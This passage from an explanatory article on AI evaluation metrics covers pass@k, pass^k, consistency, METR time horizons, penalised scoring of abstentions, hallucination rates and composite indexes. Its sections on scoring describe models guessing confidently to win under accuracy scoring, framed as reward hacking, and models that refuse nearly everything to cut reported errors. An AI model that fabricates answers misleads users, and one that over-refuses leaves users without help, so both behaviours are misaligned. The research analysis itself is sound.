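| 6 | 1 | 0.357 | 0.422 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On average, cubing a task's observed success rate overestimates pass^3, the chance that three attempts all succeed. If a task's true chance of success is 0.5, its true pass^3 is 0.125, but the cubed rate averages 0.172 over many sets of eight attempts. The error shrinks as the number of attempts per set grows.

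Averaging success rates across tasks first and then raising the result to the power k causes a much larger error. Model B's average is 0.6, and 0.6^3 = 0.216, but its true pass^3 is 0.60. The same mistake gives B a pass@3 of 1 - 0.4^3 = 0.936, when the true value is also 0.60. This calculation is correct only if every task is equally hard for the model, as it is for model A. Otherwise it makes pass^k too low and pass@k too high.

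Raising the final scores to a power also hides any change in the ranking, because it leaves the models in the same order as under pass@1. In the example, it puts A ahead of B by 0.343 to 0.216, although B has the higher pass^3.

Schmid gives the example of an airline agent that handles 70% of rebooking requests correctly. Cubing that average gives a 34.3% chance of handling three in a row. This is right for any agent with a 70% average if three different customers send unrelated requests, because each request is a new draw from all the requests the airline receives. Pass^3 instead measures the chance that the agent gets the same request right three times.

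### Four metrics on accounting tasks

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) reports four metrics from the same set of runs, so its results show how much the choice of metric matters for current models. The benchmark has 160 bookkeeping tasks, such as reconciling two ledgers or calculating a month-end accrual, set in ten invented companies. Nine models attempted each task eight times, for a total of 11,520 runs. A judge model marked each answer against a rubric with 13.7 criteria on average.

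The first metric, which the paper calls Mean Criteria@3, is the mean criterion score over three of the eight attempts. Despite the "@3", it is an average and not a best-of-three score. The other three metrics use all-pass scoring for each attempt. The table gives the percentages, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets:

| Model | Mean criterion score | Pass^8 | Pass@8 | Pass@1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
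| Claude Fable 5 | 56.4 (52.7–60.2) | 1.9 (0.0–4.4) | 20.1 (13.9–26.6) | 9.5 (6.0–13.4) |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 52.6 (49.0–56.3) | 1.9 (0.0–4.4) | 21.5 (15.3–28.1) | 7.7 (4.9–11.0) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.5 (47.6–55.4) | 2.6 (0.6–5.2) | 17.9 (12.2–24.2) | 8.4 (5.2–12.1) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 48.0 (44.4–51.6) | 0.7 (0.0–2.0) | 13.7 (8.6–19.5) | 4.1 (2.1–6.6) |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.7 (39.1–46.5) | 0.0 | 14.5 (9.4–20.1) | 4.0 (2.3–5.9) |
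| Grok 4.5 | 40.8 (37.4–44.1) | 0.0 | 13.8 (8.8–19.4) | 4.1 (2.3–6.0) |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 37.0 (33.7–40.3) | 0.0 | 11.2 (6.9–16.2) | 2.9 (1.4–4.7) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.4 (29.2–35.7) | 0.0 | 9.4 (5.0–13.8) | 2.6 (1.2–4.3) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 24.4 (21.5–27.3) | 0.0 | 1.9 (0.0–4.5) | 0.2 (0.0–0.6) |

Claude Fable 5 leads on mean criterion score and pass@1, Muse Spark 1.1 leads on pass@8, and GPT-5.6 Sol leads on pass^8. Claude Opus 4.8 is fourth by mean criterion score but sixth by pass@8. Three of the 36 pairs of models swap order between those two metrics, which gives a Kendall's tau of 0.83.

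Dividing pass@1 by pass@8 gives a model's average success rate on the tasks it solved at least once, which roughly explains why Muse Spark changes places. The rate is about 47% for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol but only 36% for Muse Spark, which solved slightly more tasks but solved them less often.

The table also shows how inaccurate the average-first calculation can be. Claude Fable 5 has a pass@1 of 9.5%, so the calculation predicts a pass^8 of 0.095^8, or less than one in a hundred million, but the measured value is 1.9%. It also predicts a pass@8 of 55%, compared with a measured 20.1%. The predictions are wrong because accounting tasks differ a lot in difficulty. Every model failed the same 93 of the 160 tasks in every run, partly because Benchek and colleagues had selected the hardest tasks from a larger pool.

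Only the first of these three leads has good statistical support. Benchek and colleagues compared the models task by task, which removes most of the variation in difficulty because the models attempted the same tasks. Claude Fable 5's lead of 3.8 points over Muse Spark in mean criterion score remained significant after correction for the 36 pairs, though narrowly. The two models' intervals overlap (52.7–60.2 for Claude and 49.0–56.3 for Muse Spark), but that alone doesn't show that the models are equal. The 1.2-point difference between Muse Spark and GPT-5.6 Sol was not significant.

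Muse Spark leads Claude Fable 5 by about two tasks on pass@8. Benchek and colleagues counted 18 tasks that Muse Spark solved at least once and Claude Fable 5 never solved, and 16 with the reverse result. If the two models were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen 86% of the time. The intervals for both models lie entirely above those for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-397B, which supports ranking the first two above the other two.

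On pass^8, the leader solved about four tasks in all eight attempts, and the next two models solved three each. If the models' successes were independent, an evaluator would need roughly 7,000 tasks to reliably distinguish the leader's 2.6% from the others' 1.9%. The metric can't rank the bottom five models because they all score zero. The paper gives these zeros an interval from 0.0 to 0.0 because its method resamples the observed tasks and can't produce a success where there was none. But a model that scores zero on 160 tasks could still have a true pass^8 of almost 2%.

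Errors by the judge model push the two repeated-attempt metrics in opposite directions. In a check against human markers, the judge wrongly rejected 21 (2.6%) of the 820 criteria that the answers had met. If such errors were independent, eight perfect answers to a task with ten criteria would all pass only about one time in eight. Real errors probably repeat across attempts, which would make the effect on pass^8 smaller, but even a flawless model might score well below 100%.

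The judge also wrongly accepted 3.2% of the criteria that answers had missed. A model that misses one criterion in every attempt therefore has a chance of up to 23% of passing at least once in eight attempts, which raises pass@8. Benchek and colleagues argue that the errors are small and apply equally to all models, so they are unlikely to affect the ranking much. But in their own check, the judge agreed with the human markers on 98.0% of criteria for Claude Fable 5 and 94.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That gap could easily determine which model ranks higher when one passes four tasks and the other passes three.

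### Customer service and consistent failure

Pass^k comes from τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark by Shunyu Yao and colleagues that tests AI agents on customer service. A simulated customer asks for a refund or a change of flight, and the agent has to follow the company's policy while it looks up and edits records. It succeeds only if the company's database ends up in the correct state. Consistency matters here because many customers ask for the same thing. An agent that approves only three of five identical, valid refund requests treats two customers wrongly.

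Later researchers found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues used the other 26, plus 165 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing and work with files. They ran 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, five times on each task. They set the models' randomness setting to zero where the provider allowed it, but results still varied between runs.

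They wanted a measure of consistency that doesn't depend on how capable a model is. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p - 1)²

This is 1 when all runs have the same result and 0 when half of them succeed. With five runs, a task can take only three values:

| Successes in 5 runs | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- |
| 5 or 0 | 1.00 |
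| 4 or 1 | 0.36 |
| 3 or 2 | 0.04 |

An agent that fails every task in every run gets the maximum consistency score, the same as one that always succeeds. The score also depends on the number of runs. A model that succeeds at random half the time has a true consistency of 0, but with five runs it scores 0.20 on average, because the runs sometimes give the same result by chance. Model A from the earlier example would score about 0.33 with five runs and 0.16 with a very large number.

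Rabanser and colleagues found low outcome consistency in all 15 models, with little improvement over two years of releases. When they combined it with the consistency of the agents' steps and costs, smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. They suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task and so vary more between runs. Consistent failure could explain part of the result too. Rabanser and colleagues themselves offer it as the likely reason why some models became more consistent on the harder GAIA questions. (They also thank readers for spotting a mistake in the outcome consistency calculation in an earlier preprint, so figures quoted from that version may be wrong.)

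On *Consistency on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an online leaderboard from the same Princeton group, the least accurate of the 13 agents solves 32.1% of the tasks on average but has the second-highest outcome consistency, 0.69. An agent with 65.4% accuracy has the lowest consistency, 0.31.

Pass^k treats these two agents very differently. With five runs per task, it is possible to calculate pass^2 from the two published columns alone, provided that the leaderboard uses the formula above:

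pass^2 = accuracy - (5/16) × (1 - outcome consistency)

The least accurate agent has a pass^2 of 22%, and the agent with the lowest consistency has 44%. The formula ranks all 13 agents in nearly the same order as accuracy does. Two of the 78 pairs clearly swap order, and two more are too close to settle from rounded figures. In one swap, an agent with 59.2% accuracy and a consistency of 0.65 overtakes one with 65.4% accuracy and a consistency of 0.31.

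Dividing pass^2 by accuracy gives the probability that a second attempt at a task succeeds if the first did. This probability is 91% for the most accurate agent, 70% for the least accurate and 67% for the one with the lowest outcome consistency. Repeated failures don't raise this probability, so it is probably more useful than outcome consistency, alongside accuracy, for judging whether an agent's successes will repeat.

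### Requiring some of the attempts to succeed

Pass@k and pass^k are the two ends of a scale. G-Pass@k covers the steps in between, as the chance that at least a given share of k attempts succeed. If the rule requires m successes, the estimate for one task is

G-Pass@k = sum over j from m to k of C(c, j) × C(n - c, k - j)/C(n, k)

Each term is the chance that a random draw of k recorded attempts contains exactly j successes. The formula equals pass@k when m = 1 and pass^k when m = k. For example, if a model succeeded in five of eight attempts, the chance that a random draw of three contains at least two successes is (30 + 10)/56 ≈ 0.71.

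The number of required successes decides which of the two example models ranks first:

| Successes required in 5 attempts | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 99.8% | 60% |
| At least 2 | 96.9% | 60% |
| At least 3 | 83.7% | 60% |
| At least 4 | 52.8% | 60% |
| All 5 | 16.8% | 60% |

Model A leads as long as three successes are enough. The intermediate rules are useful when pass^k is zero for most models, as it was in APEX-Accounting. They also help when a judge model makes occasional mistakes, because one wrong rejection does not decide the result.

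Hariri and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They applied 72 ranking methods, including pass@2, pass^2, voting rules from elections and rating systems from chess, to the results of their 80 runs. They then compared each ranking with the one by average accuracy over all the runs. On each of the four competitions, the average tau was between 0.93 and 0.95, and between 19 and 34 methods reproduced the accuracy ranking exactly. A few voting rules differed most, with a tau as low as 0.68.

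On HMMT 2025, the hardest of the four competitions, the pass@2 and accuracy rankings had a tau of 0.937, so about six of the 190 pairs of models swapped order. A larger k or a group of models with similar scores could produce more swaps, since pass@2 is the version of pass@k closest to plain accuracy and these 20 models had averages ranging from 8% to 55%.

The number of attempts had a larger effect than the choice between most of the methods. With one attempt per question on HMMT, the accuracy ranking had an average tau of 0.79 with the ranking from all 80 runs, so about one pair in ten was in the wrong order. Running each question once with the randomness turned off is no substitute for repeated attempts, since rankings from such runs had a tau between 0.64 and 0.77 with the rankings from 80 random ones.

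More attempts do not always make two methods agree, however. Hariri and colleagues prove this with an example of three models and eight questions:

| Questions | Model P | Model Q | Model R |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 questions | wrong | right | right |
| 3 questions | right | wrong | wrong |
| 3 questions | right | right | wrong |
| Accuracy | 75% | 62.5% | 25% |

Accuracy ranks P first, but the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each AI model's strength from the questions where one model is right and the other wrong, ranks Q first. P beats Q on three questions and loses to it on two, but P also loses to R on two questions, and Q never loses to R. Running the eight questions a thousand more times with the same results would not change either ranking.

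### Time horizons at 50% and 80% success

METR, a non-profit that measures what AI agents can do, publishes results at two levels of reliability. It measures how long each task takes a human expert. It also runs each model around eight times per task, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which that chance is 80%.

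The curve has the form

log(p/(1 - p)) = β × (log h - log t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At 80% success, p/(1 - p) equals 4, so

80% horizon = h/4^(1/β)

Two models can therefore swap ranks if one has a flatter curve. Suppose one model has a 50% horizon of 10 hours and a β of 0.6, and another has a 50% horizon of 8 hours and a β of 1. Their 80% horizons are about 1 hour and 2 hours, respectively. The first model solves more of the very long tasks but fails more of the short ones.

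A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *metr time horizons now 10x year* remarked that the two horizons used to move together but have recently diverged. Small differences between models in either horizon are hard to interpret because many close pairs will have overlapping confidence intervals. For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, with a confidence interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

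METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the strongest models are the hardest to rank on the 50% horizon. In METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also report that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

A different weakness of the 80% horizon is that the same proportional increase can require a small or a large gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks that took people longer were hardly more difficult for the models. A model whose 80% horizon falls in that range could therefore move from a few minutes to half an hour with a small gain in ability.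 Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase but requires a much larger gain.

Both horizons describe single attempts, so they are closer to pass@1 than to pass^k. At its 80% horizon, a model could succeed 80% of the time on every task of that length, or it could always succeed on 80% of the tasks and always fail the rest. The curve is the same in both cases, but pass^3 would be 51% in the first and 80% in the second.

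### Choosing a rule for a particular use

Pass@k fits work where a person or program can reliably recognise a correct result. A programmer with a thorough set of tests can run an agent eight times and keep a version that passes. A mathematician can do the same with machine-checked Lean proofs. In these cases a model with a low pass@1 and a high pass@8 may be the best choice.

Without a reliable check, pass@k is too optimistic. Suppose a model solves a hard task with a chance of 10% per attempt, and the user stops at the first answer that the checker accepts, up to eight attempts. The table assumes that the checker always accepts correct answers but sometimes accepts wrong ones too:

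| Share of wrong answers the checker accepts | Ends with a correct answer | Ends with a wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 57% | 0% |
| 5% | 49% | 22% |
| 20% | 33% | 60% |

Only the first row matches pass@8. In the last row, the user is almost twice as likely to accept a wrong answer as to get a right one. The APEX-Accounting rubrics are a check of this kind, but an accountant would not have them, because writing a rubric requires already knowing the right answer.

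The same number of attempts can also cost much more with one model than with another. In an experiment with a budget of up to $50 per task, the average run cost $32.36 with Claude Fable 5 and $5.25 with Muse Spark 1.1. A company could run Muse Spark six times for the price of one Claude run. If it had a reliable way to pick out the correct answer, it might be fairer to compare Claude's pass@1 with Muse Spark's pass@6.

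For work that nobody checks, pass@1 gives the share of jobs that will come out right, and it is the better guide if each job is different and one failure does about as much harm as another. Pass^k matters more if the same job recurs, such as a monthly account reconciliation or a common refund request. The company can hand over to model B the 60% of tasks it always solves, as long as it can find out which ones they are. Model A has a higher average, but the company cannot safely leave any task to it unchecked.

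Rabanser and colleagues make a similar distinction between assistants and autonomous systems. A programmer who reviews an agent's work before using it catches many of the failures. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time can be useful with that review but unacceptable for issuing refunds on its own.

The right k also depends on the use. Pass@8 doesn't help a user who will retry at most twice, and something like pass^12 suits a job that runs every month for a year. If a benchmark publishes the number of attempts and successes for each task, readers can calculate pass@k, pass^k and the rules in between for any k up to the number of attempts, so the evaluator doesn't need to guess which k they want.

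## Scoring wrong answers and abstentions

A pass rate counts wrong answers and abstentions alike as failures. Users often care about the difference, because they can look elsewhere after reading "I don't know" but may copy a confident wrong date into a report. An evaluator can separate the two by recording each response as right, wrong or an abstention and assigning a point value to each category.

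### The break-even confidence

Number-right scoring, which is the same as ordinary accuracy, gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. Penalised scoring also gives 0 for an abstention but subtracts w points for a wrong answer. If a model gets R answers right and W wrong on N questions, its score is

(R - w × W)/N

Under this rule a model should sometimes abstain. If it has a chance p of being right, answering earns p - w × (1 - p) on average and abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

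p > w/(1 + w)

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses w points, and an abstention scores 0. If a model has probability p of being correct, its expected gain from answering is 2p - 1 when w = 1, which is positive above 50% confidence. When w = 3, the expected gain is 4p - 3, which is positive above 75%. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer when w = 1, gaining 0.2 points on average, and abstain when w = 3, where answering would lose 0.6.

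The penalty can also change which model ranks first. On a test of 100 questions, model A gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40.

| Penalty (w) | Break-even confidence | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 |
| 1/3 | 25% | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 |
| 3 | 75% | -60 | 20 |
| 9 | 90% | -300 | -40 |

The order flips at w = 1/3, the difference in right answers (10) divided by the difference in wrong answers (30). If the two models know the same facts, A's guesses on the 40 questions that B skipped produced 10 right answers and 30 wrong ones. Guesses that succeed 25% of the time raise the expected score only if the break-even confidence is below 25%. Blind guessing among four options also succeeds 25% of the time, so a penalty of 1/3 cancels its expected gain. A model that abstained on every question would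 score 0 at any penalty, which is higher than A's score at w = 3 and both models' scores at w = 9.

An evaluator can get the same ranking without negative scores by giving wrong answers 0 points and abstentions t = w/(1 + w) points. For w = 3, t is 0.75, so A scores 60 and B scores 50 + 0.75 × 40 = 80. The two methods always rank models identically because one score is an increasing linear function of the other, even though penalised scoring is stricter than accuracy and this version is more lenient.

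### Why accuracy rewards guessing

The best-known argument for changing the scoring rule comes from *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They use "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement, and they attribute hallucinations partly to the first stage of training, when models learn to predict text and can't reliably learn arbitrary facts from a single mention. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

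Later training could teach the model to abstain on these questions, but developers compare models mostly by accuracy. Abstentions score zero under accuracy, so any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score. If two models are identical except that one guesses when it is unsure, the one that guesses will rank higher.

Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and SWE-bench. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gives some credit, but possibly less than it gives a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

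They propose two changes. The first is to state the penalty in the question, so that the model knows how confident it should be before it answers. Several human exams have worked this way, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Without a stated rule, developers could argue that the chosen penalty was unfair, and a cautious model would win under some penalties and lose under others. A model that knows the rule can adapt to each one. (The 2025 paper lists a penalty of 2 for a 75% confidence target, but its own formula gives 3.)

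The second change is to put these rules into the established benchmarks, because adding a few hallucination tests would have little effect while many leaderboards still reward guessing.

### Testing the proposal on four models

The same team later published an experiment in Nature. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four models the 4,326 short factual questions of SimpleQA. They asked the questions both without a scoring rule and with one. The table shows the scores out of 100:

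| Model | Rule not stated, w = 0 | Rule not stated, w = 1 | Rule stated, w = 0 | Rule stated, w = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 | 43 | 71 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 49 | 5 | 50 | 18 |
| Grok 4 | 49 | 2 | 49 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 7 | 46 | 14 |

The first two columns show scores for the same answers. Claude Opus 4.5 is last on accuracy but second with a penalty of 1, because it got only about 30% of the questions wrong, compared with 44% for GPT-5 and 47% for Grok 4. It abstained on about a third. When the question stated the penalty, Claude fell back to last place, because GPT-5 and Grok 4 gained much more from knowing the rule. The order of neighbouring models in the second column is uncertain, since each score has a standard error of 1.2 to 1.5 points. Kalai and colleagues ran every model at its default settings and don't present the results as a controlled comparison.

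The main question was whether the scoring rule would encourage a developer to adopt a method that reduces hallucinations. The method has a model answer the same question twice, check whether its answers agree, and abstain if they don't. Without a stated scoring rule, it cut GPT-5's wrong answers from 44% to 14% but also lowered its accuracy from 49% to 42%. Accuracy fell for all four models, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, the method raised every model's score.

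When the questions stated the rule, the method helped at every penalty tested (0, 1, 3 and 9). The gains at zero penalty were only 1 or 2 points and came from a different procedure, in which the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

The models did not follow the rule well even when it was stated. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the method, so they would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

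### Objections and follow-up work

On SimpleQA, removing GPT-5's inconsistent answers eliminated 30 points of wrong answers and only 7 points of right ones, so the model's responses contain information about which answers are unreliable. This counts against the strong form of the argument in *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) that a scoring rule can't teach a model when to abstain. The paper argues that language models can't detect that an answer lacks support, so they would learn abstention as just another pattern of words. The negative scores at high penalties support a weaker version of the argument, that models use this information poorly.

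It is also unclear how much of the problem comes from incentives. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues attribute the problem to both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing but don't separate the two experimentally. Its design compares questions about obscure but real items with questions that have no answer. The model's knowledge is about equally poor in both cases, but the honest response differs.

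Another objection is that a model that abstains more also gives fewer right answers. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), developers who report fewer hallucinations have often just made the model refuse more questions. Model B in the earlier example could be model A with a higher threshold for answering. The paper recommends plotting how many useful answers a model loses at each error rate, which would show whether a new model is better at every level of caution or only more cautious.

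Developers can also penalise wrong answers during training. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that a moderate reward for abstaining can reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But a harsh penalty can push a model towards abstaining on everything. In the setting analysed by *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026), this happens when the model's penalised score is negative at the start of training.

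Training with a single penalty also teaches a model a single confidence threshold for answering. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) therefore trained separate models for different penalties, while *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) trained one model to follow the confidence target stated in each question. The second approach better suits the benchmarks proposed by Kalai and colleagues, which would vary the penalty.

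Leaving the rule unstated brings a test closer to real use, since, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely specify a confidence threshold. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tested commercial systems that answer questions from a collection of documents. It applied a penalty of 4 (a break-even confidence of 80%) after the systems had answered, without telling them about it, to measure how readily each product abstains as sold. Evaluators should state the rule if they want to know how well a model can follow it, but not if they want to know how the model behaves for ordinary users.

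### Deciding what counts as an abstention

Penalised scoring, unlike accuracy, requires the scorer to distinguish wrong answers from abstentions. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), two scores for the open model OLMo 3 differed by 0.309 at a confidence target of 75%, on a scale from -3 to 1. One score used the study's main grader to identify abstentions, and the other used a search for an abstention phrase in the first sentence of the reply. The choice between these two methods accounted for 0.273 of the difference.

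Agents that use software can abstain without saying so. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tested 17 models on tasks that an agent should carry out and others where it should hold back. In 17.8% of the runs where it should hold back, the agent took no harmful action but also gave no explanation. The benchmark counts these runs as failures because the user has nothing to act on. Giving them half credit barely changed the ranking (Spearman's rho = 0.958), while full credit changed it more (0.809). Kimi K2.5, which stopped silently in 37.6% of the runs where it should hold back, gained 24.1 points under full credit.

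AgentAbstain's headline score multiplies success at acting by success at abstaining, so an agent that never acts scores zero. This removes the main loophole in penalised scoring.

### Accuracy, hallucination rate and net score on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions from Artificial Analysis, reports three metrics for the same answers. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which had 6,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The prompt tells models that it is better to admit not knowing than to give a wrong answer, but doesn't state the penalty. A judge model marks each response as correct (c), partially correct (p), incorrect (i) or not attempted (a). The metrics are

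accuracy = c/(c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c - i)/(c + p + i + a)

The net score, originally called the Omniscience Index, is penalised scoring with w = 1. Partially correct answers get zero points, so answering "25" when the key has 24.8 scores the same as abstaining.

Unlike the other two metrics, the hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions that the model did not get right. It is the share of those questions that the model answered wrongly. Multiplying it by (1 - accuracy) gives the share of all questions that the model answered wrongly.

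The table gives four models from the 2025 paper. It uses this relationship to work out the share of wrong answers and the scores at three penalties, as well as the hallucination rate of Claude 4.1 Opus:

| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Score, w = 0.5 | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 64% | 39% | 20 | 0 | -78 |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 39% | 81% | 49% | 14 | -10 | -109 |
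| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 49% | 31% | 20 | 5 | -58 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 26% | 22% | 5 | -6 | -50 |

Of the 36 models tested, Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, with GPT-5 just behind, and Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score. When the penalty for a wrong answer is w = 1, GPT-5 ranks below Grok 4, Opus and Claude 4.5 Haiku, even though Haiku answered less than half as many questions correctly as GPT-5. Haiku overtakes GPT-5 at a penalty of about 0.83. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* reports the same crossing point in a re-scoring of published results, along with seven other reversals at penalties below 2.3. At w = 3, Haiku leads the four, but a model that abstained on every question would score higher than all of them.

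Jackson and colleagues noticed this problem at w = 1 too. Refusing every question would have earned a net score of 0 and fourth place out of 36. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions. The researchers suggest that a future version could lower the penalty to 0.5.

Readers can easily misinterpret the hallucination rate. The commentary *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines it as incorrect answers divided by total answers, but gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. Under that definition, the two figures would add up to 142% of the answers. The model got about 40% of the questions wrong and had the highest net score at the time, 13 points.

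The blog Live in the Future divided GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% by its accuracy of 57% and concluded that the model gives 1.51 wrong answers for every right one. With the correct denominator, the figure is about 0.65.

### Why a low hallucination rate can mislead

A model can get a low hallucination rate by knowing very little and abstaining on nearly everything. Models C and D in the table below are made up, like A and B:

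| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstentions | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60% | 100% | 20 |
| B | 50 | 10 | 40 | 50% | 20% | 40 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 95 | 2% | 3% | -1 |
| D | 95 | 5 | 0 | 95% | 100% | 90 |

Model C has by far the lowest hallucination rate, although it answers only five questions and gets most of them wrong. Model D never abstains, so it has the highest possible rate, even though 95% of its answers are right.

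The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. If model B learned the answers to 20 of the questions it had skipped, it would have 70 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 20 abstentions. Its accuracy and net score would both rise by 20 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 20% to 33%.

In August 2026, the top model on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard depended on the metric. MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, had the lowest listed hallucination rate, at 1%. Claude Fable 5 had the highest accuracy (65%) and net score (43), which together imply a hallucination rate of about 63%.

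The current version of AA-Omniscience, v1.1, has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis removed questions that it had published or that no longer separated the models, and added new ones, so the scores are not comparable with earlier scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 at its maximum effort setting leads on accuracy (79%) and net score (67), which means it gets about 12% of the questions wrong and has a hallucination rate of roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, both 4%, followed by the small model LFM3-1.7B at 8%.

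A low rate doesn't prove that a model is weak, as the two Gemini models show. It has to be read alongside accuracy, and Artificial Analysis includes both numbers separately in its composite index.

### Choosing the penalty

The penalty w should reflect how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good a right one does. If the harm is three times as great, w should be 3. A trivia app might use a penalty close to zero, while a service that gives drug doses would need a very high one.

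Wrong answers harm some users of a public leaderboard more than others, so *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) recommends publishing the ranking at a range of penalties for wrong answers. The simplest way is to publish each model's shares of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, so that readers can calculate scores at the penalty that suits them.

In the current AA-Omniscience results, Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of both Gemini models at w = 1. At w = 3, its score would fall from 67 to about 43, and Gemini 4 Argon, which has a hallucination rate of 4%, would overtake it if it answered more than about half of the questions correctly.

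## Combining several benchmarks into one index

Different models often rank first on different benchmarks, but people who have to choose a model usually want a single ranking. A composite index provides one by combining each model's benchmark scores into one number. Its builders have to choose the benchmarks, put the scores on a common scale (normalisation) and decide how much weight each benchmark gets. The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index is a widely used example, and the company behind it publishes the rules in enough detail to analyse.

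### The nine evaluations in the Intelligence Index

The current version, 5.0.1, is a weighted arithmetic mean:

index = 100 × (w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂ + ...)

Each x is a score between 0 and 1, and the weights w add up to 1. Artificial Analysis uses these nine evaluations:

| Evaluation | What the model does | Weight | Tasks × attempts | Scoring rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-Briefcase v1.1 | Long business projects | 15% | 91 × 1 | Elo rating from pairwise comparisons and a rubric |
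| AutomationBench-AA | Office work in simulated software | 5% | 657 × 1 | Share of objectives completed, zero if a guardrail breaks |
| GDP.pdf | Questions about long documents | 5% | 100 × 5 | All-pass |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | Changes to software projects | 15% | 132 × 3 | Weighted share of a rubric, zero if a blocking check fails |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Technical jobs on the command line | 10% | 66 × 3 | Every test must pass |
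| Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | Research jobs on the command line | 15% | 70 × 3 | Every test must pass |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | Research-level physics questions | 10% | 40 × 5 | Correct answer, checked by the authors' grading server |
| AA-Omniscience v1.1 | Factual questions | 15% | 3,000 × 1 | Accuracy (10%) and 1 minus the hallucination rate (5%) |
| HLE-Diamond | Difficult academic questions | 10% | 1,000 × 1 | A judge model decides whether the answer equals the key |

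The index therefore mixes strict and lenient rules. GDP.pdf and the two Terminal-Bench evaluations, which together make up 30% of the weight, give no credit for a nearly finished task. FrontierCode and AutomationBench, which together make up 20%, give partial credit if the attempt passes their gates.

None of the nine evaluations in Artificial Analysis's index uses pass^k. Five repeat each task, but the company averages the attempts, so the index doesn't measure how consistently a model succeeds. The company reports pass^5 on AA-AnalystAgent, a data-analysis test outside the index. It could also calculate pass^3 or pass^5, without rerunning any models, for GDP.pdf, CritPt and both Terminal-Bench evaluations, which together make up 40% of the index.

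### Weight and spread

A benchmark's influence on the ranking depends on its weight and on how far apart the models' scores are. The gap that it creates between two models is

gap in index points = weight × difference in score (in percentage points)

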